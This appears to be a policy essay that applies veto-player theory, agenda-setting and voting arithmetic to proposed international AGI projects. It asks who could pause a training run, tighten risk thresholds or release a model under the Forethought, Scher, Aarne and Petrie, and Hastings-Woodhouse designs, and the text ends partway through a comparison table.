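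Judging by public statements, the United States, which would be a founder under both Forethought's plan and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, opposes binding restraint most firmly. No likely new member went as far. India saw no reason to pause its own research, and South Africa supported outside checks. The BRICS leaders, like the Trump administration, want regulation to stay in national hands, but they also want global governance in which they are represented.

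This comparison is somewhat too favorable to the development-first states. The companies that a pause would hold back are in the United States, so Belize and the Democratic Republic of the Congo can call for good governance without giving anything up. They might become more resistant to a pause once they had money in a joint AGI project.

The American position is also hard to project onto a future project that includes the United States, because Washington would have to agree to join, which would probably mean that a president had changed the policy Trump described. Joining a project meant to restrict AI would require a large change. But a president could join a project meant to build AGI ahead of China while rejecting any power to stop the work, and the main opponent of a pause would then be a founder, with a founder's rights. In that case, admitting more cautious states might be the only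 way to create pressure for restraint, whether or not they had enough votes to impose it.

Narrow limits may be easier to agree on. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A state that wants cheap medical AI gives up nothing by accepting such a ban, and a joint project would need some form of it to decide which models to withhold. Members could still disagree about how much evidence of danger justifies keeping a model from them.

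### Which organisations put development first

Speeches are selective, and another way to see what governments want is to look at the bodies they have set up. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen AI governance bodies and documents. Three of the five researchers work in Tsinghua University's industrial engineering department in Beijing, and they were mainly interested in the Shanghai organisation, which was still only a proposal when they wrote in June 2026.

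They recorded how each body admits members. They then read its founding text and scored how strongly it emphasised certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of these scores make up an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with the other three principles. The table groups the results by entry rule.

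| Entry rule | Bodies and orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Shared values | Global Partnership on AI −1.0; network of AI safety institutes −1.0; G7 Hiroshima Process −1.5; Council of Europe convention −1.5 |
| Capability | OECD AI Principles −1.0 |
| Club | BRICS statement +2.0; Seoul summit −0.5; Bletchley summit −1.0 |
| Region | African Union strategy +1.5; ASEAN guide 0; EU AI Act −2.0 |
| Open to any state | WAICO as proposed +2.0; China's 2023 initiative +1.5; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; UN dialogue and scientific panel 0 |

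Guey and colleagues concluded that bodies which screen members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to any state are more willing to emphasise sovereignty and development. All four bodies that screen members have negative scores, averaging −1.25, and none of the four open bodies does. They also scored how much each text emphasised closing the global divide in AI. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies scored high, but six of the other seven did.

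This is weaker evidence than it seems that open membership dilutes safety. Four bodies without a values test also lean towards rights and safety, and one of them, the EU AI Act, has the lowest score. Two of the four open entries are Chinese proposals, one of which grew out of the other. Without them, the average for open bodies falls from about +1.1 to +0.5. The 2023 Bletchley summit scored −1.0, although China, India, Brazil and Nigeria all signed its declaration.

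The index is a poor measure of willingness to slow AI. It adds rights and safety together, but a government can care a great deal about privacy and discrimination and have no view on training runs. It also has three principles on one side and two on the other, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. A text can therefore score positive and still strongly emphasize safety.

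Guey and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They scored only fifteen of more than a hundred AI governance bodies, choosing prominent ones to represent each bloc. They did the scoring themselves and had not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores. They scored founding texts, which can differ from what members do later. The data do not record how any government voted when safety and development conflicted.

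Even a stronger correlation would leave the cause unclear. Governments that already agreed on safety may have chosen a values test to keep the group like-minded, and China may have chosen open membership because it wanted developing countries to join. Opening an existing safety body differs because new members would have to accept or renegotiate rules already in force.

### What has become of China's AI organisation

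China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be headquartered. The signatories include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The agreement commits the organisation to making AI safe, fair and beneficial and to extensive consultation among members (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*).

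Xi presented the organization the next day as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that in the same speech he asked for greater awareness of risk and for human control of AI, and opposed putting one country's security above that of others. The last point was probably aimed at American export controls on chips, but it could also be used against any safety rule that a few states wrote for everyone else.

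Before the organisation took shape, Guey and colleagues predicted that its members would come mostly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, that it would set no political condition for entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies. The five signatories Gokce names fit the first prediction reasonably well, but they are only five of the 28 other than China. The published aims contain no test of political values.

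The researchers had also scored the proposal one out of five for its institutional structure, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The signing should raise that score, since the organisation now has founding members. Xinhua reported no voting rules, no budget and no power to inspect or restrict members' AI work. On those terms, a government can join, use the organisation's training and models, and still support or oppose a pause proposed elsewhere.

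## How the voting rule decides whether a new member helps or hinders a pause

Whether a joint AGI project would pause depends on what each government wants, how many votes a decision needs, and what happens when neither side gets them. Political scientists and economists have explained much of how this works in parliaments and local referendums, and their findings apply fairly well to a group of states, as long as the members obey the result.

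### Vetoes on a line

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compared how easily different kinds of government can change policy. He counted their veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. In the United States, the veto players are the president, the House and the Senate. In a joint AGI project, a member state is a veto player if the others cannot act without its consent.

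Suppose the members are choosing a risk cap, the highest estimated chance of a serious accident at which the project will let a training run continue. The cap is now 6% and stays there if they cannot agree. Member A wants a cap of 2%, member B wants 4%, and both have a veto. Under the theory's assumptions, each member prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. A would therefore accept any cap below 6%. B would accept any cap between 2% and 6%, since both are two points from its ideal. Both members would therefore choose any cap between 2% and 6% over the default, and Tsebelis calls this set of successful proposals the winset.

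Now the project admits member C, which also gets a veto and wants a cap of 5%. C accepts only caps between 4% and 6%, so the winset shrinks to that range. Members can still tighten the cap, but by less than before. If C instead wanted a cap of 8%, it would reject every cap below 6% and the winset would be empty.

A new veto player can never enlarge the winset. Any proposal that passes with C must also satisfy A and B, so it could have passed without C. This is true even if C is very cautious: if C wanted a 1% cap, B would still refuse to go below 2%. A veto therefore helps cautious states stop others from loosening the rules, but it doesn't help them tighten the rules.

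Tsebelis used the size of the winset to measure how stable a policy is. When the set is small, only small changes can pass, and members may not bother with those if negotiating takes a lot of effort. In his view, whether stability is good depends on whether one likes the policy that stays in place. He also noted that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", because failing to agree does not always preserve the present situation. For example, an AI model keeps getting more capable while delegates argue about a training run that nobody has stopped.

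### When a new veto changes nothing

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) shows that adding a member with a veto does not always make agreement harder. If A wants a 2% cap and B wants a 4% cap, a newcomer that wants 3% would accept every cap that A and B both accept, so its veto makes no difference. Tsebelis says that the others have "absorbed" it. The project could admit ten such states, each with a veto, without changing the winset, the set of caps that could pass.

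His real-world example comes from France, where the president's power to refuse government ordinances hardly matters when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

The effect of giving a veto to a state that puts development first depends on who already has one. Judging by their statements in 2026, the United States opposed binding restraint more firmly than India or South Africa did. If the United States held a veto alongside Britain or France, India's position on a pause would probably fall between the American position and the British or French one, so an Indian veto would add little. If only Britain and France already held vetoes, an Indian veto could block a pause that both wanted.

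This comparison considers only one issue. Tsebelis showed that absorption also works when members decide several issues together, but only if the newcomer's position on the whole combination lies within the range of the existing veto players' positions. India might take a middling view of risk and still want wider access to finished models than any founder does. Because withholding a model reduces both risk and access, India could veto that decision even though it agreed with the founders about the danger.

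Majority voting removes individual vetoes, because any one member can be outvoted. European governments normally required unanimity among their ministers until the Single European Act came into force in 1987. They then began to use qualified majorities, which need more than half the votes but not all of them. Within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. Tsebelis explains this as a change from many veto players to one collective player. The governments had also committed to completing the market, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause.

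### Nine founders and six newcomers

Suppose nine founders run a project by two-thirds majority. The most cautious tolerates a 1% chance of a serious accident, the next 2%, and so on up to 9%. Testers report that a training run carries a 6.5% chance. The six founders who tolerate 6% or less want to stop, and the other three want to continue. Six of nine is exactly two-thirds, so a vote to stop passes. If the rule instead required a two-thirds vote to continue, only three founders would support it, so the run halts under either rule.

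The project then admits six development-first states. All of them tolerate a risk of 8% or more, and none wants to stop. With 15 members, a motion needs ten votes to reach the two-thirds threshold. A motion to stop gets six votes and a motion to proceed gets nine, so both fail and the default applies.

The newcomers could also be cautious. Suppose testers put the risk of a different run at 4.5%. Only four of the nine founders want to stop, so a vote to stop fails. If the project admits six states that tolerate a risk of 4% or less, support for stopping rises to 10 of 15 and the vote passes.

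| Members and estimated risk | Want to stop | Under a vote to stop | Under a vote to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine founders, 6.5% | 6 of 9 | Run halts | Run waits |
| Founders and six tolerant states, 6.5% | 6 of 15 | Run continues | Run waits |
| Nine founders, 4.5% | 4 of 9 | Run continues | Run waits |
| Founders and six cautious states, 4.5% | 10 of 15 | Run halts | Run waits |

When a two-thirds vote was needed to stop the run, the newcomers changed the outcome both times, once causing a halt and once preventing one. The run waited in every case when a two-thirds vote was needed to proceed, since opposition from just over a third of the members was enough to block it.

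The two rules also differ in how many newcomers it takes to overturn the founders' decision on the 6.5% run. If stopping a run requires a two-thirds vote, one tolerant newcomer is enough, because six votes out of ten fall short of two-thirds. If proceeding requires a two-thirds vote, it takes nine tolerant newcomers, which would bring support for the run to 12 of 18.

The default matters because the voting rule requires more than a simple majority. Under a simple majority, it would matter only in a tie. Nine of the fifteen members would want the 6.5% run to continue, and they would win whether the motion was to stop or to proceed.

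Real members would also argue about the 6.5%. Nobody can measure the chance of a serious AI accident precisely, and a government that wants a run to finish has a strong incentive to believe the lower estimate. Requiring a vote to proceed favors members who doubt the testing, while requiring a vote to stop favors members who doubt the alarm.

Abstentions can change the result too. If the six development-first states abstained on the 6.5% run and the rule counted only votes cast, the founders would still halt it by six to three. If the rule counted all members, each abstention would have the same effect as a vote against stopping. Tsebelis calculated that in bodies requiring a majority of the whole membership, a motion needs two-thirds of those present when a quarter of members are absent, and all of them when half are absent. Some governments without frontier developers might not care enough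 to vote on a pause, so how the rule treats abstentions could decide real cases. Counting only votes cast would stop indifferent members from blocking a halt, but it would also make it easier to approve a run while cautious members were away.

Members that always vote the same way have a similar effect. If three of the fifteen would never support a halt, the ten votes needed to stop would have to come from the other twelve, so a halt would need five-sixths of them instead of two-thirds of the full membership. Procedure can also raise the number of votes needed. The United States Senate formally decides by simple majority, but it takes 60 of its 100 members to end a filibuster, in which a senator prolongs debate to prevent a vote. A delegate with a similar power could keep a run going by prolonging debate about a halt.

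### Who writes the proposal

Members usually vote on a motion that somebody else has drafted, and the drafter can exploit the default. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model local votes on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and voters either accept it or get the spending that the law prescribes if they refuse. The worse this fallback is for voters, the more the official can get. In one of their examples, voters whose bridge is in poor condition will approve a more expensive replacement than voters whose bridge still works well, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge to both.

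An AGI project's lead developer could do the same. Suppose the member with the deciding vote most prefers a run with a 3% risk and is equally unhappy with 0% and 6%. If rejecting the developer's plan means no run, the developer can win approval for a run with a risk just under 6%. If rejecting it means a smaller run at 2%, the member will accept nothing above 4%. Members could therefore protect themselves by choosing an acceptable fall-back, such as continuing at a reduced scale under extra monitoring.

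A default of waiting favours cautious members when they are content to wait. Its main weakness is that when most members fear a halt, a developer can use that fear to get a riskier plan approved. A safety body with the sole right to propose would have the same power in the other direction. If rejecting its motion meant an uncontrolled run at 9%, the member that wanted 3% would accept a complete halt.

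*The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, provides some evidence from Oregon school budgets that real voters behave this way. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often had to fall back on very little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. This guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection.

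Governments are harder to force into a take-it-or-leave-it choice than school voters, though. Romer and Rosenthal's model has a single vote, a proposer that knows what everyone wants, and voters who make no deals with each other. Delegates could reject a plan and ask for a safer one within the week. The developer would keep its advantage only if the delay hurt the members more than it hurt the developer.

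### How large a majority to require

Posner and Sykes's trade-off between slow decisions and outvoted states goes back to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Econlib reproduces the main chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which questions would come up. The harm that person expects from other people's decisions falls as the rule requires more people to agree, reaching zero under unanimity. The time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the number required, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimises the total of the two.

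Their argument gives no special status to a 51% majority, and they expected people to choose different rules for different decisions. People would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage. Applied to AGI, this supports requiring more votes to proceed than to stop, because a state outvoted on a dangerous run might suffer a catastrophe, while one outvoted on a pause loses time and money.

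A development-first government could reply that delay also kills people, if the model would have sped up medical research or improved poor harvests. The argument for unequal majorities then depends on how accurately members estimate the harm on each side, and they disagree about those estimates. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms, since a delayed medicine eventually arrives.

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning also depends on uncertainty, since people choose a fair rule because they do not know whether they will be in the majority or the minority. The two economists accepted that their analysis has little relevance for a sharply divided society with predictable coalitions, one of which already has a clear advantage. Governments joining an AGI project would know in advance whether they had frontier companies to hold back, and most would know whether they wanted speed, so each would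 press for the rule that suited its side. Cautious founders who expect permissive newcomers would do best to adopt, before admitting anyone, a rule that work proceeds only if members vote for it. Permissive founders would do best with a rule that work continues unless members vote to stop it.

The theory partly fits existing organisations. Forethought reports a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. It found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. An AGI project would be concerned with security, so its founders might want unanimity even though each new member would make unanimous agreement harder to reach.

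### The arithmetic of unanimity

Under unanimity, every member is a veto player, and a simple calculation shows the effect of adding more. Suppose each member backs a particular pause with probability 0.9 and decides independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* members agree is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all agree to pause) = 0.9ⁿ

This gives a 0.39 chance of a pause with nine members and a 0.21 chance with fifteen. The chance falls by almost half even though each new member is as willing to pause as the founders.

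If the project needs unanimity to proceed, adding members makes a pause more likely, by the same calculation. If each member independently objects to proceeding with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one blocks the run is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which rises from 0.61 with nine members to 0.79 with fifteen.

New members may be less likely than the founders to back a pause. If nine founders each independently back it with probability 0.9, the chance of unanimous agreement is 0.39. Adding one state that backs it with probability 0.5 lowers that chance to 0.19, slightly below the 0.21 that would result from adding six states as willing as the founders.

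The assumption that members decide independently is the weakest part of the calculation. They would all read the same test results, and an alarming report would move most of them together. If they always voted alike, the chance of a unanimous pause would stay at 0.9 however many members joined. With partial agreement, the chance would fall between 0.9 and the figure for independent votes. For example, if the six newcomers voted as a bloc but independently of the founders, they would count as one extra member, and the chance would be 0.35. If one government tended to oppose whatever another proposed, unanimity would be even less likely than if members voted independently.

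The word "unanimity" can also mean two things. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes a system in which any number of people who agree may go ahead from one in which the whole body must authorise every action. In an AGI project, the first system would let the United States and three partners continue a training run that everyone else had refused to join, while the second would require every member's consent. A treaty that said only that members "act unanimously" would leave unclear whether the other members could stop the run.

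Even strict unanimity doesn't protect every member from outcomes it opposes. Douglas Rae argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because people seem unable to escape the authority of others in collective decisions. In a joint project, a lone cautious member has to live with a run it fears if stopping requires unanimity, and a lone impatient member has to live with a halt it opposes if proceeding requires unanimity.

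### Side payments, hold-outs and bought votes

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes according to its own view of the pause, but governments also bargain. Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, explains how compensation can produce unanimous agreement between people who start out opposed. Suppose a pause brings a gain of 20 units to each of six cautious members and a loss of 5 to each of the other nine. The six gain 120 in total and the nine lose 45, so the six could fully compensate the nine, perhaps with computing time or guaranteed access to the next model, and still be 75 units better off.

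If members could bargain without difficulty, they would agree to every pause whose total benefits to them outweighed the total harms, regardless of the voting rule or the number of members. Adding members that put development first would increase what had to be offered in return for a pause, but would not prevent it. This is an argument for wide membership, since several governments have already asked for access and training that richer members could supply. But it holds only if the cautious members have something to offer and the others believe their promises. A state that gave up its place in the AGI race might reasonably doubt that the winner would still share the benefits.

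Bargaining itself takes time and effort, and requiring unanimity makes it harder. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that when everyone must agree, each voter has a monopoly on its own consent, which the deal cannot do without. Any of the nine could demand most of the 75 units of surplus, and if several did so there would be no deal. They expected rewards to go to whoever seemed most stubborn and unreasonable, and agreement in large groups to be almost impossible. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* they added that each extra party makes agreement harder, because each one feels less responsible if the talks fail.

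When a decision does not have to be unanimous, its supporters can replace a hold-out's vote with another member's. Some American towns allow an exception to their zoning rules unless owners of 20% of the nearby property protest, so a builder can ignore one neighbour who demands too much. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a decision takes six members in a project of fifteen states but four in a project of nine. Each state therefore has less to gain from holding out in the larger group, which partly offsets the dilution of the founders' votes.

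Hold-outs can hurt safety even when they delay a run. If states often blocked harmless runs to get paid, members would start treating every objection as a demand for money. A delegate with a genuine warning would then struggle to be taken seriously.

Members can also trade votes on different questions, which political scientists call logrolling. A state with little interest in pauses might support one in return for votes on how the project shares its computing power. Trading helps a minority that cares intensely about one issue, including a cautious minority. In the fifteen-member project, though, it is more likely to help those who want the 6.5% run. Under a vote to stop, the cautious side would need four more votes to block the run. Under a vote to proceed, the run is still blocked after enlargement, but its supporters need only one more vote, down from three before the newcomers joined.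 They would most likely get it from the founder that tolerates 6%, since the run is only half a point above that limit.

Outsiders can also buy votes. If proceeding requires unanimity, a rival that wants to hold back the project needs to win over only one member, and the same is true of a company that wants to keep its training run going when stopping requires unanimity. States with little at stake in frontier AI would probably charge the least. Another method is to recruit sympathetic new members, as governments on both sides of the whaling dispute have done in the International Whaling Commission.

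### Members who leave

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that people stay in the group and mentioned migration only briefly. Governments can leave a treaty far more easily than citizens can leave a country, so an outvoted government will weigh obeying against leaving. A state with no frontier developers would gain little by leaving and would lose access to the project's models, but a state with its own chips and companies could leave and finish the training run itself.

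Suppose the three most tolerant founders in the fifteen-member project own most of its computing power. If the vote to proceed fails by one, they can withdraw and resume the run in one of their countries without the project's testers, and the cautious members lose their oversight. Cautious members who expect this may approve the 6.5% run so that they can still inspect the next one. The threat to leave then works like extra votes, but only for members that could continue alone. Some proposals would build the approval rule into the chips so that a departing member could not continue without approval.

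A powerful state may also refuse to join. According to Forethought's note, the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, because the Authority would not adopt weighted voting. States accept unanimity more readily because no one can outvote them, and the note lists better compliance among its strengths. Founders may therefore have to offer the strongest AI powers a veto to persuade them to join, even if that makes it harder to stop a training run.

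A threat to leave is weaker when it comes from cautious states. If they lose a vote to stop a training run and walk out, training continues without them, and their citizens are still at risk if the run goes wrong.

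## Who could stop or force a pause under the voting schemes proposed for AGI

Several researchers have published voting rules for AGI work in enough detail to calculate who could stop a training run and whether a new member would change that. Forethought proposes that nine governments build AGI together, while Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition restrict it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips on which new rules take effect only after certain governments have signed them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project that the US government runs alone, but a joint project could copy the expert board and the rules for pausing.

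Nobody has tried any of these schemes. Forethought says the details of its own plan are almost certainly wrong, and some gaps in the rules are probably points an author had not yet decided.

### Who holds the votes

Forethought's proposal would give members votes in proportion to equity, the share of the project they own. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

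Most decisions need more than half of the votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, which include releasing a model and choosing the values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals also uses this kind of double majority.

The model for this plan is Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on how much each member used the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start. The founders capped later members' combined votes at 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision still needed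 the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European votes.

Scher and colleagues propose a council in which the United States and China decide by consensus, so either country could block a proposal. Each council member could also veto the decisions of the technical body that monitors training runs.

Aarne and Petrie would attach a small security processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. The processor might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Changing the processor's rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the "approvers", probably a few major states or blocs. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock. The technology was still a proposal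 in 2025.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of civilian technical experts legal power over the project. Each new stage of a model's development would need approval from a supermajority of the board. Before each vote, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

### Pausing a training run

Under Forethought's plan, a run continues until members vote to stop it. The plan doesn't list pausing among its examples of major decisions, so a pause would presumably need only a simple majority. The United States could then pause a run alone, and the other members, who would hold at most 48% of the vote, could never pause one against its wishes. The American share stays at 52% however many countries join, so wider membership would not change this.

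If the founders added pausing to the list of major decisions, a pause would become harder, because the United States could no longer order one alone and the others would still need its consent.

Members could instead agree in advance when a run must stop. Forethought's draft treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety measures. Members would adopt the policy by two-thirds of the votes, and it could require a halt whenever tests found a particular dangerous ability. If the United States ignored the policy, the other members would have to enforce it, but the draft treaty lists enforcement as a major decision, which the United States can block.

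Forethought would also put kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of all the founding countries access to them, to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. A switch that needed all nine leaders to agree would not work, because the United States could refuse, so Forethought presumably means that one founder or a few could act without the rest. If so, a cautious founder that lost the vote could still stop the run. The draft treaty does not mention the switches, and the plan does not explain who could turn the machines back on.

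Kill switches may also be hard to combine with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to disconnect the data centres from outside networks, which would rule out a remote switch. In her design, even the US president would have to stop a run through a designated person inside the project. A Japanese prime minister would likewise depend on someone at an American data centre to carry out an order to stop.

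Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, it is easier to prevent a run than to stop one. The United States or China can keep a run from starting by withholding its inspectors' approval, but once it has started, either can veto the technical body's order to pause it. China could therefore keep a Chinese run going after the monitors had found something alarming. If neither country vetoed the pause, either could later veto the body's decision to lift it. These runs are small by frontier standards, which limits the danger as long as the ban on larger ones holds.

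The council could also admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. If India joined, it would gain a veto over pause orders but not over the start of a run, because the draft reserves the power to block a start for American and Chinese inspectors. A cautious India could still keep an existing pause in force.

With Aarne and Petrie's chips, the approvers could pause all frontier work by letting the rules expire. Enough approvers could prevent this by extending the old rules. The table shows how many would have to refuse before the chips lock.

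| Signatures needed to extend the rules | Refusals needed with three approvers | Refusals needed with six approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 6 |
| A majority | 2 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two of three approvers want a halt, and then three more join who do not. If a majority can extend the rules, the two could lock the chips before the new members join but not after. If everyone must sign, either of the two could lock the chips before or after. If one signature is enough, the third approver could keep the chips running even before the new members join.

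Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the rules, so that no state can hold the whole system hostage. They also consider giving every approver a veto over continued development. They argue that this could be desirable because development would have global and possibly existential consequences, and the veto would let it continue only with the consent of all the major stakeholders.

A state might bypass the limits on its own chips and then refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's. A lock would also be very damaging if it shut down the AI that hospitals and banks use. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the veto could cover only chips used for research. Chips that run finished models would fall back on a permanent set of permitted uses, though this would be hard to build into early versions. A development-first state might accept a pause on those terms, since its existing services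 would keep working.

Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme makes a run easiest to stop. Any staff member who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt it, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. She suggests requiring a supermajority to resume, so a run would stay paused if the board could not agree. She accepts that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt runs, but thinks the need for senior approval within about an hour would limit the harm.

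She does not fix the size of the board or of the supermajority. One of her models is a US nuclear safety board with up to five members. If a five-member board needed a two-thirds vote to resume a run, it would need four votes, so two cautious members could keep the run paused. But if a sixth member joined and voted with the other three to resume, they would have exactly two-thirds, and the run would restart. A small minority can therefore lose its power to block when a single member joins, even if work stays paused by default. A rule that any two members could keep a run paused, whatever the size of the board, would avoid this.

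### Tightening a threshold

Aarne and Petrie argue most directly that wide membership weakens restraint. If every approver must sign a new restriction, the rules can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. They add that a larger group of approvers will generally be more risk-tolerant and take longer to agree, which matters because AI changes quickly.

The first part of this is arithmetic. Adding a member can raise the highest tolerance in a group but can never lower it. Suppose each approver's tolerance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 10% risk. The highest among *n* approvers then averages:

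highest tolerance = 10*n* / (*n* + 1)

The figure is 7.5% with three approvers, 8.6% with six and 9% with nine. It rises even if the newcomers do not put development first, although it would rise more if they did. It does not change if the most tolerant government is already an approver.

The same reasoning gives the opposite result when work can continue only if every approver signs. The least risk-tolerant approver then sets the limit, which averages 10 / (*n* + 1) percent and falls from 2.5% with three approvers to 1% with nine. So the argument that larger groups take more risk depends on the old, looser rules staying in force when the group fails to agree.

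Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. After a serious accident, for example, governments might ban all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. If every approver had to sign each exception, the most cautious one would determine how quickly the rules loosened. But governments could not add restrictions if new evidence showed they were needed, and better training methods could eventually make even the smaller, permitted computations dangerous.

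The cap that Scher and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. The council can change it only by consensus, which they present as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but any member can then block lowering the cap as well as raising it. The head of the technical body can change the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Because better training methods make a fixed cap less restrictive, the council would have to keep lowering it, and each new member would be one more government that could refuse.

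Scher and colleagues propose that training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body maintains the list, and any council member can veto additions. This veto favours caution, because a new method stays forbidden until the members accept it. A cautious newcomer would therefore be more useful for keeping methods off the list than for lowering the cap on training compute. Members can also veto exceptions for uses such as medical technology, which could lead to conflict with a newcomer that joined to get those exceptions.

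Under Forethought's draft treaty, changing the scaling policy would presumably take two-thirds of the votes, as adopting it does. The founders together hold 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If one founder with an average share of the votes refused to tighten the policy, the others, including the United States, would need votes from newcomers, who could ask for something in return.

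The project also limits training outside it, initially to 10^27 FLOP. Changing that limit is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably raise or lower it alone. A development-first state that wanted to train a larger model itself would have to persuade the United States rather than the other members.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as changing which abilities the technical teams must report. This makes the reporting rules easier both to tighten and to loosen, so a few permissive new members could reverse a cautious board's changes. Moving to the next stage would still need a supermajority.

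### Releasing a finished model

Under Forethought's plan, a model stays inside the project until members vote to release it, which counts as a major decision. The United States can block a release alone, and so can any four founders, because the remaining five fall short of the six required. The non-founding shareholders together have 33% of the votes, just too few to block a release, but they could block one if joined by a founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes.

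Development-first newcomers therefore could not force a release that four founders opposed. Forethought's draft treaty lacks this protection because it requires only two-thirds of the votes and does not count founders separately. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach that threshold. Before newcomers bought any shares, it would need the support of almost all of its eight co-founders. Once newcomers held most of the 23% on sale, it could get the votes from them instead and release a model that all eight co-founders wanted to withhold.

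This calculation counts every share, but some shares probably carry no vote. The draft treaty offers countries in good standing a part of the profits but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that the reserved 10% does not vote. If only voting shares counted, the United States would start with 52 of 67 points, or 78%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would need allies only after other countries had bought more than 11 points. On this reading, admitting countries would make a release harder, while selling the same shares to companies would have no effect.

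The founders could protect their veto physically. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, if this proves technically feasible, and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine parts. Four founders could then prevent the model from running even if the United States ignored the vote. This would probably not help them stop a training run, since the chips need the weights throughout training.

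Intelsat limited how long a veto could last. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, but this fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days, according to Forethought. The United States could then go ahead with only Canada, Japan and Australia. A similar rule in an AGI project would let the cautious founders delay a model for two months but not withhold it indefinitely. Forethought thinks pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable, so the founders might accept this, but only if testers could finish their work in that time.

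The plan does not specify whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project. If internal use doesn't count, the United States could approve it by simple majority and use the model for further AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse avoids this by requiring a supermajority before the model is used internally, and again before it gets access to more systems or computing power. But her board would judge only technical safety, leaving strategic uses of the model to other officials.

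Scher and colleagues' proposal mostly limits training, while the chips Aarne and Petrie describe could also limit how people run models. But it is often impossible to tell from a computation whether someone will use the result to cause harm, so the approvers would still have to rely partly on inspections.

### The four designs compared

The table shows what each design would do if the members could not agree, and how a new voting member would change it.

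| Design | Pausing a run | Tightening a threshold | Releasing a model | Effect of a new voting member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Run continues unless the United States votes to stop it; kill switches might let other founders stop it | Old policy stays; the United States can block a change | Model waits; the United States or any four founders can block release | None on a vote to pause; can help the United States release a model if the treaty does not count founders separately |
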